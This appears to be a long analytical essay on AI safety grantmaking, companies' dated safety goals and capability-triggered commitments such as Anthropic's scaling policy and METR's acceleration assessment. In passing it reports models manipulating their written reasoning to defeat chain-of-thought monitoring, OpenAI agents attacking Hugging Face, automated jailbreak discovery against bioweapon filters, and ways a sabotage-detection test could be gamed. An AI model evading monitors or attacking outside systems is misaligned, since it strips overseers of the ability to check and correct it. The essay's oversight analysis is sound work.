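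The other reason is that the funder expects a wave of new donors. It argues that money received today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. In the two-period example, if other donors will later bring D times the funder's present budget, the best share to spend now becomes (1 + D) / (1 + (1 − p)²), up to a maximum of 100%. If D is 0.5, the funder should spend 75% now even when p is zero. If D is 1, it should spend everything now, whatever its timelines.

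Coefficient Giving has applied the same reasoning to causes where AI timelines hardly matter. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, justifies faster spending on global health by pointing to the other money expected to arrive and the time organisations need to scale up. He adds that the foundation Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner, has long wanted to spend faster. The whole increase in AI safety grants is therefore not a reliable measure of how far the funder's timelines have moved.

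Real funders also can't simply choose a spending rate, as the funder in Cook and Corlouer's model can. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. Under Coefficient Giving's faster process, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved $10 million for him to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

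Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. This lets the funder commit early to a large plan while holding back about a third of the money until it knows more. Resolution has no other funder yet, but it hopes to raise money from several sources once it has shown some success.

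### Hedging across timelines

Coefficient Giving budgets for more than one AI timeline. Since 2025 it has had a team for the case in which transformative AI arrives within the next few years. *Claire Zabel*, Coefficient Giving's profile of the team's leader, describes the team as finding and carrying out new projects that would be especially helpful in that case. The funder's other AI teams each cover a subject and spread their grants across short and long timelines. Coefficient Giving also thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if timelines are long.

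A separate team for short timelines can pursue projects that would be useful only if AI arrives by 2028, and the funder can enlarge or shrink the team as its forecast changes. Staff who have to weigh every proposal against every possible date can easily end up favouring projects that are acceptable for all dates over ones that are excellent for a particular date. But a project for short timelines may use up people or goodwill that the field would need later, and the team has less reason than the funder's other staff to notice this.

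Small organisations find hedging harder because they have only one team to allocate. In 2025 the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, though it left its existing advice on other problems online. To support its case that AGI might arrive by 2030, it cited a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the average forecast of the time left until AGI had fallen over five years from about 50 years to about five.

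A commenter who admired the decision objected to this evidence. To settle the Metaculus question, an AI has to pass tests of coding and general knowledge, assemble a complicated model car and imitate a person. It does not have to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks, or learn new tasks as quickly as people do, so it might meet these requirements long before it could replace office workers.

80,000 Hours agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy, and said it had cited the question mainly to show how much forecasts had changed. Internally, it defined AGI differently, as AI that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It also thought that AI might become strategically important before meeting that definition, by automating AI research.

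The mismatch could make the Metaculus date too late as well as too early, since an AI could transform office work without being able to build a model car. Events since 2025 have made the change of focus look wiser, but the commenter was right about the evidence. A large fall in the forecast shows that forecasters changed their minds. An organisation that wants to use the date itself has to check that the question describes the AI it is planning for.

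### Too late or too fast

Grants take time to become research. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after starting. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now think likely, much of this hiring will happen afterwards. Resolution is investing heavily in automating its research, which may let it use such AI instead of being overtaken by it. A funder that waited until 2028 to start such an organisation would probably get even less research from it before AI could do most of the work, and later grants could not make up for the lost time.

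Moving fast also has drawbacks. Ord warned in 2014 that rapid growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Hiring also partly moves capacity from one organisation to another. Resolution's founders came from Timaeus and the AI Security Institute's alignment team, so some of its capacity is a loss to a government body that was already doing similar work. When money grows faster than the number of skilled people, new grants can end up raising salaries and moving researchers around. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. This favours spending some of the extra money on training, which helps only if there is time for the trainees to contribute.

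Long timelines would create a different problem for organisations that grew expecting more money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Anthropic had done so by late November. The future income of groups that scrutinise AI companies therefore depends partly on how investors value those companies.

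If AI progress stalled, timelines would lengthen and AI shares would probably fall, so the field would have less money when it needed the money to last longer. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One had got an estimate of 10% from an AI model but would have guessed higher. Chen also suspected that some of the field's biggest donors were heavily exposed to AI.

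One reply was that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled. That seems only partly right. Each year's work would be less urgent, but there would be more years to pay for, and researchers who left for lack of money might not come back.

A funder can reduce this risk by keeping some money for long timelines in investments that do not rise and fall with AI companies. Its grantees can also avoid permanent costs. Suppose Tidewater receives $30 million for two years. It could spend $15 million a year and then depend on a renewal, or it could spend $12.5 million a year, mostly on computing power and fixed-term posts, and keep $5 million to fund a core team for two more years at $2.5 million a year. Under the second plan, Tidewater would spend a sixth less in the years that matter most if timelines are short, but it would still exist in 2030 if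 timelines are longer and the funder has stopped paying.

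## Safety goals with dates

Tidewater's target for its sabotage test has a date and a pass mark, so in January 2028 its staff can say whether they hit it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published dated goals, and enough of the dates have passed to compare what the companies promised with what they did. In most cases the company that set the goal also decides whether it has succeeded. Some goals are for activities, such as writing a report or spending part of a budget on safety, and others are for results, such as a working method of controlling very capable AI.

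### Superalignment

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade, so even if the team finished on time, it might not have had long to put its solution into use.

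The team planned to build an AI that was about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it align stronger systems. To make the first AI trustworthy, researchers would use other AI systems to help judge work that people find hard to assess. They would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models and check that their methods caught them.

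OpenAI also promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the problem over the next four years.

A footnote to the announcement said that a solution had to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. This is a demanding standard, which OpenAI could not meet just by saying it had succeeded. But OpenAI named no panel or test, and researchers who disagree about how hard alignment is would probably also disagree about whether someone had solved it.

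OpenAI never made clear how to count the computing power it promised, although this promise looks much easier to check. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source familiar with the team's work, who said the team was never told whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. Under the last schedule, nobody could have shown that the company was behind until the fourth year.

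The promise also covered only computing "secured to date", which made it smaller than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 chips in July 2023 and doubled the number every year (both figures are invented). On the most generous reading, the problem would get 200 chips throughout. That is 20% of the total at first but 2.5% three years later, when the company would have 8,000. OpenAI had also said that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have argued that their computing counted towards the promise.

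The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team. Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

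Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to get it more chips. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start.

OpenAI presented the change as a reorganisation. Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, by Holmes, describes the alternative as keeping the researchers cloistered. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to learn mainly by testing the models the company was building. There is a case for having safety researchers work alongside the people who train the models, but the reorganisation left OpenAI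 without a team whose stated job was to meet the four-year goal.

The deadline is now about seven months away. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement, so it is very unlikely to meet the goal. Missing such a hard research goal would be forgivable, and OpenAI had said from the beginning that it might fail. But the company could have kept its promise about computing power simply by deciding to. The team published some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the sources said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

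### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic has set more dated goals, and they are smaller. It set the first ones in February 2026, when a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for handling increasingly capable AI, introduced a public roadmap. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes the goals as a "forcing function", something that makes people do work they might otherwise put off. Many of the goals require several departments to cooperate, and Anthropic hopes a public date will get them to prioritise the work. It also hopes other developers will publish their own goals.

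Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met each goal. The complete roadmap is available to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Everyone else sees a version with redactions, which Anthropic says protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the earlier wording, so outsiders can at least see when a goal changes.

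The table gives the original goals and what had become of them by the latest update, on 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no further goal set |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
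| Check more systematically that training follows Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find ways around safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; two areas added |

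Anthropic has not marked any goal as missed, partly because it has moved one deadline and retired one goal.

The data report was meant to lead to a new goal on the same subject. Anthropic had promised to publish that goal within six weeks or announce that it would not, and on 5 May it announced it would not. It said it was already working on a major project to improve data retention for some future models, and that internal processes would keep the work moving without a public date. They may do so, but without that date readers can no longer check whether the project is late.

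On the same day, Anthropic moved a deadline for one of its two security projects from 15 May to 30 September. The project was to find out how Anthropic's main work would run under extreme security, including on networks cut off from the outside world. Its first phase was to list what this would need and estimate the cost and time. Anthropic said the people working on it could do more good by speeding up the long list of ordinary security improvements. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, when powerful AI might arrive.

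Anthropic has said it will try not to weaken its safety goals simply because it cannot carry them out, though it allows changes that reflect a better understanding of the risks. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason explains a change, since a company that is running late can nearly always name more urgent work its staff were doing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic's roadmap contains "public goals" rather than commitments. He is right that little in it binds the company, but a goal can still be useful if the company has to explain publicly any change to it.

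### The goals due in July, September and October

For the July goal, Anthropic had promised ambitious proposals for managing the AI industry's risks worldwide, with requirements that tightened as the risks grew. It counted its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), dated June, as meeting this goal. Under the framework, governments would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose the findings. The framework also proposes spending on defences against biological and cyber attacks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments would have the authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

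The framework makes substantial proposals, but they are about what governments should do in the near term. In October Anthropic wrote that policymakers may also need to control the pace of AI development, because AI that automates research could move faster than both safety work and government. It has therefore set a new goal on this, due on 15 January 2027. Another goal, on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, is due on 15 December 2026.

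The two security projects were due on 30 September, and Anthropic says it "broadly achieved" both. For the extreme security project, it listed the controls it would need and built prototypes to test how much they would slow people down. It did little on physical security, which the original description had included, because it put other work first. It plans to run some of its AI systems in isolated environments soon, having changed its mind about isolation since May. If the project prompted that change, that is a good argument for having finished it.

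The other project was a way to prove that an AI's output came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. This would help reveal whether an intruder had altered or replaced the model. Anthropic built a prototype that works on its live systems. During this work, it began digitally signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one harmless fault. It also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because it thinks it can get enough assurance without the narrower method the old name suggests. The broader approach may be good engineering, but changing a goal's description while grading it makes the grade harder to check.

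The October goal concerned Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic has kept the public version up to date and measures how well each model it assesses follows the document. Its recent safety reports also use evidence from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The company tested its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned, though less extensively than it intended.

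Anthropic had also promised to check a representative sample of its training data against the Constitution. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A later run on another sample found nothing either. The training data may well be fine, but a check that cannot detect problems would give the same result. Anthropic could test the check by planting examples that clearly violate the Constitution and seeing whether it finds them.

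In July, Anthropic changed the deadline for updating its public Constitution. The deadline had been 90 days after an internal update, and is now 90 days after Anthropic deploys a model trained on the updated version, inside or outside the company. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it can give the company much more time. If Anthropic changes the document on 1 July and deploys the model on 1 October, the deadline moves from 29 September to 30 December.

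Anthropic kept this rule when it retired the rest of the goal. It says it is considering which goals would help alignment most and will publish more later. For now, the roadmap has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy but none for alignment.

The goal on safeguards went best. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI past its safeguards. It wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all these people together. The resulting automated system competed with human submissions on eight questions and three generations of the filters that guard against biological weapons. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

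This is much better evidence than a statement from Anthropic that its testing has improved, because the company chose the human comparison eight months before it announced the result. The 24 comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same eight questions. A crowd might also find a wider variety of attacks, even if its best ones are weaker. Anthropic judged the results itself and has promised to publish more detail. Meeting the goal means that Anthropic has become better at finding holes in its safeguards, which it still has to fix.

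Anthropic stated its confidence in several of these goals in advance, but in words rather than percentages. It was "highly confident" about the two April goals and had "moderate confidence" about the jailbreak method. Percentages would let readers eventually score the company's forecasts about itself, as Open Philanthropy scored its staff's predictions about grants.

The dates also have to fit Anthropic's expectations about AI. The company thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself as early as the start of 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the long list of security improvements meant to protect its models from theft and tampering is not due until July.

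### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI's newer targets are for AI capabilities, but they also create deadlines for safety work, because the safeguards have to be ready when the AI is. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced the targets in October 2025. They were an AI "research intern" by September 2026 that would significantly speed up human research, and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028 that could run its own projects. Altman said the company might totally fail to meet these targets.

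OpenAI declared the first target met on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026). It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Part of this definition was already public in March, when The Decoder reported that Pachocki spoke of handing over tasks that would take a person a few days. The September definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much help the AI may have. It also omits Altman's earlier description of an intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips.

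Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000 worth. Researchers who ran experiments were each running more on average than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company had also gained a lot of computing power. Attendance had fallen at some teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues with failing experiments, and one team had stopped holding them.

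OpenAI measured 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. That is about 25 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, which a researcher could reach by leaving a single agent running around the clock. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as more than three days of research output, but it measures only how long the agents ran, including any nights spent on failed experiments.

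OpenAI's data on success are more relevant. The company used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, excluding unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Those tasks are at most one day's work, whereas the definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

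The day after the announcement, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the result itself. The article described the figures as probably accurate but pointed out that nobody outside the company could check them. It suggested watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before, though this test would be slow and its result would also depend on how much computing power the company buys.

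To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the figure about human help, even though that figure weakens its case, and warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its usage figures. It said it had met the target "according to our measurements", and the definition is modest enough that the claim may well be true. But the definition is also so loose that the claim is hard to disprove. An agent that finished a three-day task one time in five, with a researcher correcting it every few hours, could arguably qualify.

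The researcher due in 2028 is a much harder target. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies to argue that agents do well mainly where success is easy to verify, and that real research can be much messier. This fits OpenAI's finding that people still do nearly all the planning. It also means that meeting the first target is weak evidence that the company will meet the second.

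OpenAI has not described the second target consistently. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a true automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by then AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. In September the company described a researcher working under human supervision. People may prefer a supervised researcher for safety reasons, but it is also easier to build than an autonomous one. If OpenAI announces success in 2028, readers will need to know which version it has achieved.

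### Whether safety work is keeping up

In October 2025 Pachocki presented a safety plan along with the capability targets. It had five layers, from an AI's values to the security of the whole system around it. As The Decoder reported it, the plan had no dates of its own. One of its main research areas was chain-of-thought faithfulness, which means keeping an AI's written reasoning an accurate account of what it is doing.

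Eleven months later OpenAI had its intern, but this part of the plan was in trouble. Kahn describes an essay, published with the September announcement, in which Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". Its newest model could manipulate that reasoning, and models could sometimes finish complex tasks without writing out their reasoning at all. He said no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

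OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Computing power used for the affected kind of training fell by 59% in a week on Astra-class models, but it rose by 17% on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%, though the restrictions may have made Astra safer to work on.

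Altman and Pachocki think alignment researchers will need AI's help to make enough progress, which was also the idea behind Superalignment. In 2023, OpenAI set a deadline for solving the alignment problem. Its deadline now is for building the AI researcher, and it says it will slow down or stop if it cannot make its systems safe enough. That promise gives outsiders no date on which to check whether the safety work is finished.

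### Activities, results and who grades them

An organisation controls its own activities, so it can fairly promise to complete them by a date, and outsiders can blame it if it fails. Some of these promises are so easy to keep that outsiders learn little from them. Anthropic has promised that by 15 January it will either publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to, so it can miss this goal only by staying silent. OpenAI's 20% promise was much harder to keep, so it should have come with a way of counting. If the company had published how many chips the work used each quarter, outsiders could have seen a shortfall well before the team broke up.

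Results matter more, but they are harder to promise and grade. Tidewater could spend its whole grant as planned and end up with a test that misses most sabotage. Its nine-in-ten target avoids that problem but still leaves the staff some freedom in how they grade themselves.

Suppose the test really catches 80% of planted sabotage. If the staff plant ten acts, the test has a 38% chance of catching at least nine and appearing to pass. If they run three such trials and report only the best, the chance rises to 76%. In a single trial of 100 acts, the chance of catching 90 or more is below 1%. The staff can therefore get a passing result without falsifying anything, by choosing a small trial or repeating it after a bad result.

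Tidewater can prevent this by having outside reviewers plant the sabotage and by setting the number of acts and trials before anyone sees a result. OpenAI could do the same for its automated researcher well before March 2028. It would need to publish the kinds of project the AI must complete, how often it must succeed and how much help it may have, then let an outside evaluator check the internal records. Anthropic gave METR internal data for its November estimate, so an AI company can allow this kind of check.

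## Commitments triggered by capability instead of date

OpenAI's promise to slow down if it cannot make its systems safe enough has no deadline. Outsiders could still hold the company to it if OpenAI named in advance the test result that would make it stop. People in the field call this kind of promise an if-then commitment. As Holden Karnofsky explained in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a developer whose AI model has a certain dangerous capability must hold the model back until certain safeguards are in place. He thought the models of 2024 were too weak to cause the catastrophes he had in mind, such as the spread of biological weapons, but that this could change quickly and unpredictably. A developer that can't predict when it will need a safeguard can still specify which capability would require one.

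### The parts of a commitment

Tidewater's promise about its AI graders is a small example.

| Part | Tidewater's version |
|---|---|
| Threshold | An AI agent completes a year-long safety-research project without help |
| Test | Three outside reviewers check the result |
| Margin | None |
| Safeguard | Tidewater stops using AI graders within 30 days, until people have rechecked the grades |
| Who decides | The reviewers |

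The missing margin is a serious flaw. If the reviewers need five months and Tidewater takes its full 30 days, the agents will go on grading for about six months after they became too capable to trust. Tidewater could avoid this by acting when agents complete shorter projects. Suppose agents become too capable at project length H, testing and responding take L months, and the length of project they can complete doubles every D months. Tidewater should then act at a project length of:

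H / 2^(L/D)

H is 12 months and L is six months. If D is six months, Tidewater should act when agents complete a six-month project. If D is three months, the trigger should be a three-month project, and if D is two months, a six-week project. The rule contains no date, but Tidewater can't set it without forecasting how fast AI will improve. If it chooses the six-month project and D then falls to three months, it will have three months instead of the six it planned for.

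AI companies need a margin below each capability threshold. Even if the model a company has just tested is safe, the next one may be well past the threshold before anyone can test it, and some safeguards take longer to build than a model does.

### Anthropic's first policy and its imitators

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, and required the next level when a model passed a capability threshold. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would require.

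OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary, but the policy had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without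 equivalent safeguards.

The policy's main success came that same month, when Anthropic introduced ASL-3 safeguards. These mainly protect against people with modest resources using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and they include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers. Nobody had to predict years earlier that it would need them in May 2025. But ASL-3 was affordable, and Anthropic could introduce it without help from rivals or governments.

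### The third version

Anthropic came to doubt that it could do the same at higher levels. On 24 February 2026 it released version 3.0 of the policy, whose development Karnofsky led. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. At a later threshold, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop governments from stealing Anthropic's models, but this is now only a recommendation. The policy also no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable.

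In exchange, Anthropic promised a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, along with the dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. By then its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous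 results are weak evidence to take to a government, and American politics had moved towards competition and growth. Finally, some of the safeguards may be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also cite the company's argument that it has a strong incentive not to admit crossing a threshold if crossing means a pause or very expensive safeguards.

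Their first reaction to the new version was negative. A pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and breaking a promise to pause would have damaged its reputation. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable while carrying on will not have the same effect. They also worry that companies which copied Anthropic's framework will now weaken their commitments too, without adopting the new reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability.

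They still came to prefer the new version because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise nobody would keep. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it is a problem for plans that relied on such promises, such as the 2024 plan for buying time. Anthropic withdrew the most demanding commitment before any model had tested it.

### The threshold for faster research

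The new policy soon proved hard to apply to AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic has defined the threshold for this capability in at least three ways in little more than a year.

| Version | Anthropic reaches the threshold when |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
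| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |

The threshold in the first row had a more demanding counterpart, for "dramatic acceleration", which became the basis of the second row. The wording in the third row comes from a summary by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The July change raised the pace of progress required, but it also lets Anthropic reach the threshold by expecting that pace, before any model has shown it. If progress on some index averaged 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024 but reached 15 in its fastest sustained stretch, the February rule would require 20 points in a year and the July rule 30.

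In its first risk report, in February, Anthropic called the risk from automated research very low, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed this assessment and found the evidence inadequate because the survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of newer evidence, including its own tests.

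*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, says that by August Anthropic's models were doing so well on its best task-based tests of research ability that the tests were no longer informative. Anthropic now rated the risk low. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

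Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version, which METR read. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

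### METR's assessment

That review accompanied a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

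METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so a test of public models alone would have missed part of the change. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than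 its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how strong the case is.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That conclusion depends partly on how one reads the condition about AI's role. If the pace has doubled and AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. This falls slightly short of the threshold if AI alone must double the pace. Under Cotra's summary, AI only has to plausibly explain the overall doubling.

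Anthropic had recently said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Giving that reason allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met without conceding that its August report had been wrong. Outsiders therefore still don't know whether or when Anthropic crossed the observed version of the threshold. According to METR, it may have done so by mid-July.

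### How much evidence should be enough

Measurements are so uncertain that the burden of proof greatly affects when a 2x threshold triggers action. Suppose estimates keep the same relative uncertainty as METR's 1.9, which has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that must act as soon as it cannot rule out a doubling would act at a measured 1.36x, where the top of the interval reaches 2. A company that must act only once it is confident of a doubling would wait until 2.53x. Anthropic took the cautious approach with biological weapons in 2025, adding safeguards while it was unsure whether they were necessary. On research speed, however, Anthropic said in its public August report that the threshold had not yet been reached, although its own estimate was close.

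Adding the word "expect" was sensible, because a company that waits to observe a dangerous capability has no time left to prepare for it. But it also makes the trigger a forecast, and Anthropic's policy would be easier to check if the company stated how likely a crossing must be before the commitment applies. Suppose that being caught unprepared would do ten times as much harm to a developer and everyone else as preparing too early. If p is the chance of crossing the threshold before the safeguards could be ready, preparing now is better when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%). A developer that waits until a crossing is more likely than not has waited much too long on these figures.

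Forecasters have recently underestimated acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. A margin based on those views would have been too small.

Measurement is also getting worse. On 20 November, METR published another assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A combined index can stay useful longer than any single benchmark, but it mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and choosing which problem to work on is not such a task.

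### Changing the rules near the line

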